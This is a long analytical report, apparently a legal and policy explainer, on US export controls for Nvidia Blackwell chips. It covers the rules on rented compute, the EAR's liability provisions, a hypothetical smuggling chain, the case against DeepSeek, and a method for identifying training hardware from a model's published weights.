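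Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips that Chinese subsidiaries bought in this period. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* repeats an estimate of hundreds of thousands, which the South China Morning Post attributed to one unnamed source. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies points to a surge in orders from Southeast Asia, but data-centre construction was also booming there, and the orders do not show who owned the buyers. McGuire's judgement that the purchases were "very likely at scale" is informed but does not include a number. Chinese subsidiaries probably did buy the chips in quantity, since Chinese companies badly wanted them and sellers had some reason to think that BIS would not object.

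### What happens to the chips already bought

General Prohibition Ten of the EAR normally forbids anyone to use, store, move, finance or service an item while knowing that a violation involving it has occurred. If BIS was right that the headquarters rule had applied throughout, an operator who understood this could not lawfully keep running a data centre full of unlicensed B200s.

BIS said in its May guidance that, until further notice, "bona fide operators" of data centres whose activities otherwise comply with the EAR do not have to stop the "ongoing use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of advanced chips "because of this guidance".

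Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement* (2026) interprets this as covering chips that a data centre received without a valid licence. Baker McKenzie thinks it "seems to provide relief" from General Prohibition Ten, but points out that BIS does not define a bona fide operator. This caution is sensible because, read literally, the sentence means only that the guidance itself does not require anyone to switch off a chip. It does not address the seller's liability or allow the operator to buy more chips. In the next paragraph, BIS directs companies to its procedure for reporting their own violations, which it would be unlikely to do if it considered the past sales lawful.

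The Foundation for Defense of Democracies wants BIS to start revoking Chinese companies' access to the chips instead. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, challenged Kessler about the guidance at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on 14 July 2026. According to Legis1 (2026), a congressional news service, the concern was that Chinese companies might be free to keep Blackwells they had acquired through "smuggling or other loopholes".

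The worry about loopholes is well founded. A ByteDance subsidiary that bought B200s for Malaysia in 2025, believing in good faith that no licence was needed, looks like exactly the kind of operator BIS had in mind. The worry about smuggling is weaker, though the vagueness of "bona fide" gives some grounds for it. The guidance resolved a doubt about sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China. There was never any such doubt about shipping Blackwells into China, so the operator of a cluster in Inner Mongolia would have no reason to stop "because of this guidance" and gets no obvious protection from it. An operator that knew smugglers had supplied its chips would also struggle to show that it was bona fide.

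BIS also announced on 10 July that it was easing export controls for the United Arab Emirates. The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) reported that a new rule gave G42, an AI company under Emirati control, access to advanced American AI technology without a licence. The licence requirement for companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent stayed in place, and BIS still described it as applying "at present" when it next amended the chip controls, in November 2026.

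### Why renting a chip is not exporting it

The EAR cover exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items. When a company in China rents time on a server in Malaysia, the server stays where it is and keeps the same owner. The company sends programs and data to the server over the internet and receives the results, which may include the weights of a newly trained model. It gets most of the value of the chips without taking possession of them.

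BIS took this position long before the current controls. It concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud service was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The typical cloud customer at the time rented ordinary servers, but the same reasoning applies to renting a thousand B200s.

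The exemption has limits. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) notes that giving a foreign customer remote access to controlled technology, such as restricted technical data on a server, can count as exporting it. American citizens and companies may also need their own licence to support certain activities. Neither limit would usually prevent a Chinese company from training a commercial chatbot on rented chips.

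A harder case is a data centre that a local company builds for a single Chinese customer. Suppose a Malaysian operator orders thousands of B200s because ByteDance has agreed to rent all of them for their whole working life. The buyer is headquartered in Malaysia, but BIS guidance refers to items "for" Chinese-headquartered entities as well as exports "to" them, and an investigator could argue that these chips were in practice for ByteDance. The operator would reply that ByteDance bought a service, and that BIS had said since 2009 that such services were not subject to the rules. As most practitioners understood the law in February 2026, the operator had the better argument if it was a real business and not a front for ByteDance.

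BIS may now want to revisit this point. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) warns that in November 2026 the agency made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese-headquartered companies used remotely. Those assertions would put clusters like the one reported for ByteDance at risk.

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia. American investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rentals could be lawful, but the diversion, if it happened, would be a crime. An operator that only rents out its chips may look much the same from outside as one that has secretly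 sent some to China, since both can show purchase orders, a Malaysian address and Chinese customers.

### The May 2025 statement on training AI models

On the day BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, it also published a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. The statement addresses cloud providers that train models for companies headquartered in China and other D:5 countries. BIS warned that a licence may be needed when a party knows the model will serve a military-intelligence purpose or help develop weapons of mass destruction.

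That warning covers a supplier who sells chips to the cloud provider, a provider who puts chips it already has to such a use, and Americans who support the training. In the provider's case, BIS was treating a change in what a data centre does with its chips as a possible in-country transfer, even though the chips stay where they are and the same company still owns them.

The licence requirement depends on what the provider knows about the model's purpose. A provider that trains a shopping assistant or a general chatbot for a Chinese company does not need a licence merely because the customer is Chinese. General-purpose models complicate this, because an army can use a model built for consumers. But a provider who knows only that military use is possible is in a different position from one who knows that it is planned.

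BIS also warned that a foreign company that does such training could be put on the Entity List even if it has broken no rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The Entity List is BIS's list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled items. For a cloud provider that depends on buying new Nvidia chips every year, being listed could be worse than a fine.

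So the statement gave a Malaysian operator a reason to ask ByteDance what it was training and for whom, but it did not make the rental unlawful.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been trying to give BIS clear authority over rented chips. An earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act, introduced in 2024, stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The Senate had not voted on it when the official spoke to Reuters six weeks later, and still had not passed it by 16 November 2026.

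The bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS can regulate, alongside exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. It would not ban anything by itself, and BIS would have to write rules to set which chips, customers and uses needed a licence. The Office of Senator McCormick (2025), one of the Senate sponsors, gave the example of a Chinese firm that wants to rent a cluster of controlled chips in an overseas data centre. The Commerce Department could require a licence for that if it found a risk to national security.

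Supporters of the bill disagree about how much it would cover. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends passing it but argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. The brief also says that existing controls do not "clearly reach" rented computing power, which is weaker than saying they don't reach it at all. The House vote is good evidence that legislators thought BIS lacked a clear power, but it does not prove they were right.

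BIS eventually acted without waiting for the Senate. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and adds a new section, 744.24. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000. For the B200, that works out as:

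12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips

A data centre can therefore rent a Chinese customer a few hundred B200s without reaching the threshold, but not the thousands a company would want to train a leading model. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the chips among several sites, because BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as one.

The rule mostly regulates the supply of chips to the data centre, which BIS already had the power to control, and treats a later change in how the centre uses them as an in-country transfer. BIS's authority over existing services is less certain, because no chip has moved and nobody has changed its use. Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. BIS names "future export restrictions" as the consequence for those that continue without one, and it could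 impose these without proving that the rental itself was a violation.

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". This supports the view that ordinary rentals were outside the EAR in February 2026, because an extension would have been unnecessary if the existing controls had already covered them. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that social media companies use. That describes the software that selects videos on TikTok but not ByteDance's chatbots, so an operator that rents ByteDance a large Blackwell cluster may need to know which of the two is running on it.

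## Who could be liable: sellers, intermediaries and DeepSeek

If Blackwell servers did reach Inner Mongolia, several companies probably handled them on the way, and each may or may not have known the destination. American law can punish them in either case, though in different ways, and it can also punish a company that only uses the chips.

### The prohibited acts

Section 764.2 of the EAR, in BIS's *Part 764*, lists the ways to violate the regulations. These are the ones that matter for smuggled chips:

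- doing anything the regulations prohibit, such as exporting, re-exporting or transferring a chip without a required licence (paragraph a)
- causing, aiding, inducing or permitting somebody else's violation (b)
- soliciting or attempting a violation (c), or conspiring to commit one (d)
- dealing with an item while knowing of a violation that involves it (e)
- making false statements to BIS or another US agency, or concealing material facts from them (g)
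- doing anything with intent to evade the rules (h)

Because attempts count, a seller can be liable even if customs officers stop the servers at the airport.

Paragraph (e) extends liability furthest beyond the exporter. It appears again, in slightly different words, as General Prohibition Ten in BIS's *Part 736*. The prohibition covers ordering, buying, selling, lending, using, storing, transporting, financing and servicing an item, and it applies to violations that are about to occur as well as to past ones. No licence exception overrides it. It therefore still applies to a smuggled chip long after the smuggling, including to each new owner who learns the chip's history. But it covers the chip and not what somebody makes with it, and a person who downloads DeepSeek's V4 isn't using the chips that trained it.

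An owner who discovers that a chip was involved in an export violation has lawful options. Anyone who reports a violation, their own or another company's, can ask BIS for permission to keep using the item. If BIS agrees, later use is lawful, although the original violation remains punishable. Returning the item to the United States requires only a notification.

### What counts as knowledge

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines knowledge under the EAR to include "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will occur. Investigators can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning others. Deciding not to ask does not protect a seller who suspects that a customer is a front for DeepSeek.

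In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard to the definition of knowledge and dropping the phrase "high probability", but the definition in force still has the older wording. BIS therefore has to show what a particular seller was aware of, not just what a careful seller would have noticed. The gap between the two is narrower in practice, because the definition treats "reason to know" as equivalent to "know", and a seller who had the warning signs in its own files will struggle to deny being aware of them.

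In an older case, the exporter Unisol sold thermal cameras to three Latin American countries without licences, after ignoring a warning about their control status. According to GW Thompson Law, BIS charged Unisol with acting with knowledge of a violation, although it could have charged the simpler offence of exporting without a licence.

It is less clear when a company knows something. Export Law Blog, discussing a similar charge against another exporter, pointed out that neither the definition nor section 764.2 settles whether a company knows whatever any of its employees knows. At a company like DeepSeek, the engineers running a training job can see what kind of chip they are using but may not know how it got there, while the person who arranged the purchase may know.

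BIS can also make companies aware of violations by publishing information about them. Peter Lichtenbaum, a lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, writes in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025) that before 2022 BIS mostly applied General Prohibition Ten to companies that had reported their own violations. He says this changed after Russia invaded Ukraine, when BIS published a list of aircraft that had apparently flown into Russia or Belarus in violation of the EAR. After that, a company that refuelled or repaired one of those aircraft could hardly claim not to know about the apparent violation.

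BIS had published nothing comparable about a cluster in Inner Mongolia when the official spoke to Reuters. An anonymous remark to a news agency is much weaker notice than an official list of aircraft with their tail numbers. Still, a contractor who was servicing Blackwell machines for DeepSeek and read the story would have had good reason to ask where the machines came from.

### Civil and criminal liability

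An exporter can owe a civil penalty without having meant to do anything wrong, because the civil provisions in the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties* don't mention state of mind. But when knowledge is part of the prohibited act, as in General Prohibition Ten, BIS has to prove it even in a civil case. So a company that ships a B200 to China by honest mistake has committed a violation, but a company that mistakenly receives one generally has not.

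The Secretary of Commerce can revoke a violator's licences, ban it from exporting controlled items, and fine it. The statute caps the fine for each violation at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments have raised the fixed amount to $374,474, according to the eCFR's *§ 6.3 Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*. This 2025 figure stayed in force for 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*, the White House budget office cancelled the next adjustment because a government shutdown had prevented publication of the October 2025 price data needed to calculate it.

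The fixed amount hardly matters for AI servers, because twice the transaction value exceeds it for any sale above about $187,000, and a single eight-chip B200 server costs more than that.

BIS can settle for much less than the maximum penalty, especially if a company reports a violation before investigators learn of it. Exyte, which builds semiconductor plants, did so and paid $1.5 million when the maximum was over $5 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026).

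A criminal conviction requires that the person acted "willfully". Courts generally take this to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation it broke. The maximum penalty is a $1 million fine and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. A convicted defendant also forfeits the exported goods, the proceeds, and any property used to commit the crime.

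In a criminal case, prosecutors have to persuade a jury beyond reasonable doubt. BIS imposes civil penalties through its own administrative proceedings, under *Part 766* of its regulations, after giving the accused company notice and the chance of a hearing.

### A hypothetical shipment

Suppose Nvidia sells 2,000 B200s, on boards of eight, to a server maker in Taiwan. The server maker builds them into 250 servers and sells those for $100 million to a Malaysian-owned company, which says it will run them in its own data centre near Kuala Lumpur. The Malaysian company instead resells them to DeepSeek for $120 million, and a freight forwarder flies them to China. Nobody applies for a licence. This example is entirely invented, including what Nvidia and DeepSeek do.

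The clearest violation is flying the chips to China. In February 2026 BIS was not enforcing the licence requirement on the two earlier sales, because neither customer was Chinese-owned.

**The Malaysian buyer** re-exported controlled servers to China without a licence. BIS could fine the buyer up to $240 million without proving that it knew about the requirement. Criminal prosecutors would have to show that the buyer knew the shipment was unlawful, and its story about the data centre would help them do so.

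That story may itself be a violation. The ban on false statements covers those made to a US agency "indirectly through any other person", so a false end-user certificate that the buyer gave to the server maker could be enough. A buyer that meant to keep the servers but later changed its mind could still be liable if it didn't report the change, because BIS treats such statements as continuing in effect and requires whoever made them to report any material change of intention in writing. To avoid liability for the re-export, the buyer would need either a licence or proof that the servers never left Malaysia and that DeepSeek had rented them there.

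**The freight forwarder** is liable under General Prohibition Ten if it knew, or was aware of a high probability, that it was carrying controlled servers to China without a licence. The prohibition covers anyone who transports or forwards the item, so the forwarder's classification under the EAR makes little difference. The EAR definition of "forwarding agent" is limited to somebody in the United States, so a forwarder in Kuala Lumpur would probably count as an intermediate consignee, an agent that helps to deliver the goods.

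The forwarder probably lacked that knowledge if the buyer described the cargo as ordinary office computers and the papers looked normal, but it had that knowledge if it agreed to swap the labels. BIS could also try to charge an innocent forwarder with causing or aiding the re-export, since paragraph (b) doesn't mention knowledge. The forwarder's best defence would be truthful shipping papers and a record of having asked about the licence.

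**The server maker** has a good defence if it believed the servers would stay in Malaysia. Its belief would depend largely on what it knew about its customer. If it was aware of a high probability that the servers would go on to China, selling them violated General Prohibition Ten, and it may also have aided the re-export. If it knew this was unlawful, the sale could be a crime.

The server maker would be at greater legal risk if a Chinese group secretly owned the Malaysian company through shell companies. Under the published text, the sale would then have needed a licence, whatever the server maker knew. An honest mistake about ownership would protect it from a criminal conviction but not necessarily from a fine.

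**Nvidia** sold to a legitimate manufacturer and has the strongest position of the four. To hold it liable for that sale, BIS would have to show that it knew where its customer's customer was going to send the servers, or that it caused the re-export. An honest sale two steps earlier is unlikely to count as causing it. Nvidia could still become liable later if it learned that the servers were in China and its engineers kept helping DeepSeek run them, because that would be servicing an item with knowledge of a violation. It would avoid that charge by stopping its support once it knew.

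A bank that financed the resale, or a company that repaired the servers in Inner Mongolia, could be liable on the same basis, even if it played no part in the smuggling.

### The red flags

What a supplier should have noticed is the subject of BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published on the day BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. It contains eleven red flags:

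- The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began.
- It did receive some before then, but has received far more since.
- It gives only a residential address, for more chips than a private person could use.
- It has little or no presence online, or its English website differs suspiciously from the one in another language.
- The supplier can't find out where the chips will be installed, or where the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent is.
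- The delivery papers name a recipient, such as a freight forwarder or a bank, that would have no use for so many chips.
- The customer shares an address, or nearly does, with a party on a US restricted list.
- The end user's address is a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company.
- The purchaser's address is in a country for which the chips need a licence.
- The data centre can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space for the servers.
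- A customer that rents out computing power can't confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

None of these flags is a violation, and some are weak evidence. Many honest data-centre companies in Southeast Asia started after October 2022 because the AI boom began then. Renting chips to Chinese customers was generally lawful, so the last flag is mainly a reason to look more closely at the customer.

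The question about the data centre is more useful, because a front company can't easily fake the answer. Nvidia lists an eight-chip B200 system at roughly 14 kilowatts, so 250 servers need about 3.6 megawatts before cooling, which a company with only a rented office doesn't have. BIS recommends that suppliers get a written statement from the data centre and, as best practice, visit it or use an independent auditor.

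BIS also wants suppliers to look more closely at sites with 10 megawatts or more for such servers, because those sites could be used to train large models for Chinese companies. Ten megawatts can power about 700 of these servers, or 5,600 B200s. The hypothetical order is well below that threshold but would be enough to train a model like V4-Pro. A smuggler could also split a bigger order among several small sites.

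BIS says in its general "Know Your Customer" guidance that its advice on red flags "does not change or interpret the EAR", so the flags matter mostly as evidence. If a supplier checks the list, finds problems and ships anyway, it has documented its own awareness. Refusing to look is also risky, because BIS warns exporters not to "self-blind". Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* (2025), a law-firm analysis, predicts that BIS will use the guidance this way, building cases on awareness of a high probability where it can't show that a supplier was certain.

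The best protection for the server maker in the example would be a file, made before the sale, with the buyer's ownership records, a signed certificate of where the servers would go, and a report from someone who had visited the building. A clever buyer could still fool the server maker, but BIS would have a hard time proving that the company knew about the deception.

### The case against DeepSeek

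Since training a model is not an export, the most direct case against DeepSeek uses General Prohibition Ten. It has five premises:

1. The chips were subject to the EAR.
2. Somebody violated the EAR in getting them to DeepSeek.
3. DeepSeek ordered, bought, stored or used them.
4. When it did so, it knew of the violation or was aware of a high probability of one.
5. BIS had not authorised what it did.

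The first premise holds if the chips were B200s or B300s. The second is very likely true if they were in mainland China, because the licensing policy makes it hard to believe that anyone had a licence to send them there. Neither premise depends on who the smuggler was, so BIS could in principle prove that the chips had entered China unlawfully without identifying any company in the chain.

BIS has more or less answered whether training a model on a chip counts as "using" it. *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) warned companies "in the United States and abroad" about advanced Chinese chips, and named three models of Huawei's Ascend. BIS thought somebody had probably broken the EAR by designing or making them with American technology and without a licence, and concluded that merely using one could lead to fines or imprisonment. If running an Ascend counts as use,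 then so does the training DeepSeek allegedly did on smuggled B200s.

DeepSeek allegedly planned to credit Huawei chips as a cover story. If those chips were advanced enough to fall under 3A090, then under BIS's reading in that guidance, DeepSeek would be admitting to a different violation of the same rule.

Lichtenbaum thinks BIS has interpreted General Prohibition Ten too broadly in some respects. BIS officials told industry groups that the prohibition covers a company whose part someone else later builds into a server containing an Ascend chip. He finds the legal basis for that unclear, because the company arguably isn't using or servicing the chip. This is a good objection for parts suppliers, but it doesn't help DeepSeek much, since running a training job on a chip is using it in the ordinary sense of the word.

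DeepSeek would have a better argument if another Chinese company owned the cluster and rented it out. BIS has long treated computing power as a service rather than an item, so DeepSeek could say that it bought a service and that only the owner used the chips. BIS would probably reply that its position on cloud services concerns whether the provider has exported anything, not who is using a smuggled chip. The regulatory text supports BIS's reading, but the point is open to dispute.

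The premise that DeepSeek knew of a violation would need the most evidence. DeepSeek had trained R1 on the cut-down H800, so it knew about the export limits. If it then took delivery of thousands of better chips, it very likely wondered how they had got past the rules. A seller might have shown it a forged licence or claimed that the chips came under an exception, but DeepSeek would have had strong reasons to doubt either story.

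The official's claim that DeepSeek would remove technical traces of American chips would, if true, support an inference of knowledge but not prove it. A Chinese company might hide its use of American chips to please a government that wants it to buy Chinese ones. Removing the traces, or telling the public that the model ran on Huawei chips, would not by itself be a false statement under section 764.2, because the section's false-statement paragraph concerns what people tell US agencies. Telling BIS investigators that the model ran on Huawei chips could be one.

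DeepSeek could have reported the violation and asked BIS for authorisation to keep using the chips, but nobody has suggested that it did.

**Causing or joining the shipment.** BIS could also accuse DeepSeek of taking part in the smuggling. In the example, DeepSeek agreed to buy the servers while they were still in Malaysia. If DeepSeek knew the servers would be re-exported without a licence, it conspired in the re-export, and it may also have caused the re-export by placing the order. This case doesn't depend on what "use" means or who owned the cluster afterwards, but it needs evidence from before the flight, such as a contract, a deposit or messages between the companies.

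If DeepSeek instead bought the servers from a dealer in Shenzhen who already had them, it had no part in bringing them into China. The dealer's sale would still have been an unlicensed transfer within China, so the purchase could involve DeepSeek in a violation separate from the smuggling.

If the official's account is accurate, a civil case against DeepSeek is legally plausible. The main facts still missing are who supplied the chips, what DeepSeek's managers knew and when. A criminal case would require all of these facts and proof of wilfulness.

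### Whether US law can reach DeepSeek in China

One objection is that it makes no practical difference whether DeepSeek violated the EAR. An American court can't compel DeepSeek's managers in Hangzhou to appear, and BIS can't send agents to Inner Mongolia to read the serial numbers on the company's servers.

Under American law, the export rules apply to foreign companies such as DeepSeek. The Export Administration Regulations define a "person" to include foreign citizens, foreign firms and governments. In a provision about old equipment in Libya, the Bureau of Industry and Security also describes the ban on dealing in unlawfully exported items as covering "a non-U.S. Third Party". The chip provides the link to the United States, wherever its user is.

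China objects to the United States applying its chip rules abroad. When BIS issued guidance on Huawei chips in May 2025, it said in the press release that using them "anywhere in the world" would violate US export controls. BIS later removed those words but kept the guidance, and China threatened legal action against companies that complied with it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025). The edit had little legal effect, because the guidance still covers people and companies abroad. But a Chinese company that follows US rules on which chips it can use may face legal trouble at home.

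The other part of the objection concerns enforcement and is right about some remedies. Prosecutors can indict a person in China but normally can't hold a trial until that person is in custody. A fine is hard to collect from a company that keeps no money in the United States. Evidence would be a problem even in BIS's own proceedings, where it has to prove knowledge. BIS can demand records, but a company in Hangzhou can refuse, so most of the proof would have to come from intelligence or from companies further up the supply chain.

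BIS can also act without DeepSeek's presence or cooperation by issuing an order denying it export privileges, which would bar others from supplying it with items subject to the EAR. Under General Prohibition Four, that bar applies to everyone, including businesses outside the United States. BIS normally issues such an order as a penalty for a violation, but it can issue a temporary one to prevent a violation it considers imminent. An order wouldn't change DeepSeek's lawful access to Blackwells, since it already has none. But it could take away DeepSeek's chance of buying the H200 and its access to a great deal of ordinary American software and equipment.

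The Entity List is easier to use because BIS can list a foreign company for acting against US national security or foreign policy interests without establishing a violation, as it had already warned cloud providers (BIS, 2025). Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* compares this to a "secondary sanction", since it can punish conduct outside the reach of the EAR. Listing DeepSeek would therefore not show that it had broken any rule.

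BIS can also seize chips within its physical reach, such as those passing through an American airport. Individual managers risk arrest when they travel to a country that has an extradition treaty with the United States. Canada arrested Huawei's chief financial officer in 2018 in a case about sanctions on Iran. After a conviction, a court can order the forfeiture of money in American bank accounts.

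These measures could make DeepSeek's next cluster more expensive and travel harder for its managers, but they would not undo the training of V4. They work much better against intermediaries. A server maker in Taiwan or a data-centre owner in Malaysia needs a steady supply of new Nvidia chips, banks in dollars, and sends staff to trade shows in California. It also has the invoices and emails that BIS would need to prove what DeepSeek knew.

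## What is known about DeepSeek's chips, and which breach each account implies

The most detailed account of how DeepSeek got Blackwell chips came from The Information in December 2025, more than two months before the official spoke to Reuters. Its unnamed sources said that Blackwell servers were first installed in real data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them. After server-equipment companies inspected the installations, smugglers dismantled the servers and shipped them to China, according to Bloomberg. Tom's Hardware, drawing on the same report, adds that shell companies bought the servers for sites in Southeast Asia, that the inspectors also checked export compliance, and that the smugglers carried the servers across the border in suitcases. The Information put the number of chips in the thousands, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on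 Nvidia Chips* (2026).

A scheme like this would get past the site visit that BIS recommends to suppliers. The visitor would find a working data centre, with power, cooling and rows of running servers, but couldn't tell whether the servers would still be there a month later.

Nvidia told The Information that it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which it said "seems far-fetched". DeepSeek did not respond. Smugglers could have carried just the chip boards in suitcases and bought everything else in China. Carrying whole servers that way does sound far-fetched, since an eight-chip B200 server weighs around 140 kilograms and thousands of chips would fill hundreds of servers. Nvidia's lack of evidence is only weak evidence against smuggling, because Nvidia would learn about a site mainly from the inspections that the smugglers had planned for.

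In February 2026 the official added a location, Inner Mongolia, but gave no proof. Outsiders can't tell whether the official was relying on American intelligence, which would provide a second, separate source for the claim that the chips went to China, or on the same people as The Information.

### What DeepSeek has disclosed

DeepSeek used to be fairly open about its hardware. It said it had trained V3, its flagship model of December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. When it released V4 in April 2026, it said only that it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips.

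Huawei claims that its chips did part of V4-Flash's training, but it did not specify which stage, so they may have done little of the computation. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, point out that "training" covers several stages. Pre-training, the main run, takes most of the computation. Post-training, which refines the model, is lighter work and often consists of running the model to generate and score answers.

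DeepSeek claimed less at the release than the cover story the official had predicted, since a developer can optimise a model for a chip without training it on that chip. Its silence about the training chips is not very suspicious in itself, because Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no public sign of the training chips for more than 40 per cent of the models it analysed.

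In July 2026, a leaked transcript of a private meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors circulated online. Bloomberg had not verified it, according to Fortune (2026), although people familiar with the matter said Liang's frustration over the reports was one reason DeepSeek paused its fundraising. In the transcript, Liang says DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's "B-series".

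Tech Buzz China and Cunningham consider the four-to-one ratio reasonable for running a finished model. For pre-training, they estimate that one GB300 does the work of eight to ten Ascends, which would make Liang's allocation equivalent to 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s. That is close to what V4-Pro would have needed, so the size of the allocation doesn't rule out pre-training on Huawei chips.

DeepSeek probably didn't use Huawei chips for V4's main training run, though, because it released the model in April and was still waiting for Huawei's training chips in the summer. Liang told investors that he expected Huawei to start delivering them in the fourth quarter of 2026 at the earliest, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. In November, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relayed a Chinese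 newspaper's report that DeepSeek would use Ascend chips for its next generation of models.

So Nvidia chips probably did most of the training, but they needn't have been Blackwells. V3's main training run took a little under two months on 2,048 H800s. V4-Pro's run needed about three times as much computation, so the same cluster could have finished it in five or six months. That would be slow for a leading developer, but possible. V4's existence is therefore poor evidence that DeepSeek had Blackwells.

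### How a model's weights can identify a chip

On 12 November 2026, Unemployment Labs published much better evidence in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Its author, Will DePue, is a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit. He used only the weights that DeepSeek and other developers had published, without leaks or insiders.

The method depends on how training starts. A developer first fills the model with random-looking numbers, which training then adjusts. In PyTorch, a widely used programming framework, a generator makes these numbers from a starting value called the seed. The same seed and settings always give the same numbers, which lets engineers repeat an experiment.

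A graphics processor does this job with many threads, which are workers that run in parallel. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, explains that a large initialisation uses 2,048 threads for each of the chip's processor cores. The number of threads therefore depends on the chip:

| Chips | Cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (SXM version), H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
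| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

Each thread has its own sequence of numbers. The threads fill one position each, in order, and then the first thread fills the next empty position and the cycle repeats. The first thread's second number therefore goes into position 270,337 on an H800 but position 303,105 on a B200. Given the same seed, the two chips produce the same numbers in a different arrangement.

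Training overwrites most of these starting values, but not all. A language model has a row of weights for every token in its vocabulary, and developers often reserve some tokens that never appear in the training text. The rows for those tokens keep their starting values almost exactly. Other weights keep what DePue calls a "weak but measurable relationship" to their starting values. *SeedPrints*, a separate paper from 2026, reports that random initialisation leaves lasting traces specific to the seed. This supports this part of the reasoning, but *SeedPrints* does not test whether the traces identify a chip.

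DePue did not know the seeds, so he searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and thread layout and kept the one that best reproduced the surviving pattern for each model. He then tested that combination, unchanged, on weights he had left out of the search. A search that large will always find something that fits a little by luck, but a lucky fit should fail on new data.

### The results for V4

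V4-Flash matched the layout of a B200 or B300, and V4-Pro matched that of a GB200 or GB300. V3 matched Hopper, which agrees with DeepSeek's disclosure, although the method can't distinguish an H800 from an H200 because they have the same number of cores. Four models from three other Chinese companies also matched Blackwell. The latest readable models from Alibaba, Tencent and several others still matched Hopper.

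DePue measures the strength of a match in sigma, or how far it stands above random variation. By chance alone, the best match in the whole search should reach about 8 sigma. The strongest evidence for each of the six Blackwell models ranges from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest single test he reports reaches 20, so chance is not a plausible explanation for these results.

A systematic mistake in the method would be a better explanation, and DePue tested for that too. He applied the method to 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time. One was Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, which matched the 152-core layout. Nvidia had said it used the GB200 for one phase of that model's training.

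DePue also ran ordinary PyTorch on real chips. *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that a B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's starting values almost perfectly, 445 of them bit for bit, while an H100 could not reproduce them. DePue put his code and samples of the weights online so others could repeat some of the tests. Four days after publication, Antipov wrote that nobody had yet independently confirmed all the findings.

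The only alternative DePue found is AMD's MI300X, which an operator can configure to use 148 or 152 of its processing units. Nvidia and AMD chips carry out one of the calculations slightly differently. Of the 377 values in V4-Flash's weights where that difference shows, 363 matched Nvidia's result and none matched AMD's. The same test was inconclusive for V4-Pro, but DePue still thinks AMD very unlikely because DeepSeek would have had to set up a whole cluster in an odd way. The MI300X also needs a licence for China, so the legal problem would remain even if DeepSeek had used AMD chips.

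The case for V4-Flash is therefore about as strong as evidence from outside a company can be, and the case for V4-Pro is only a little weaker.

### From initialisation to a training cluster

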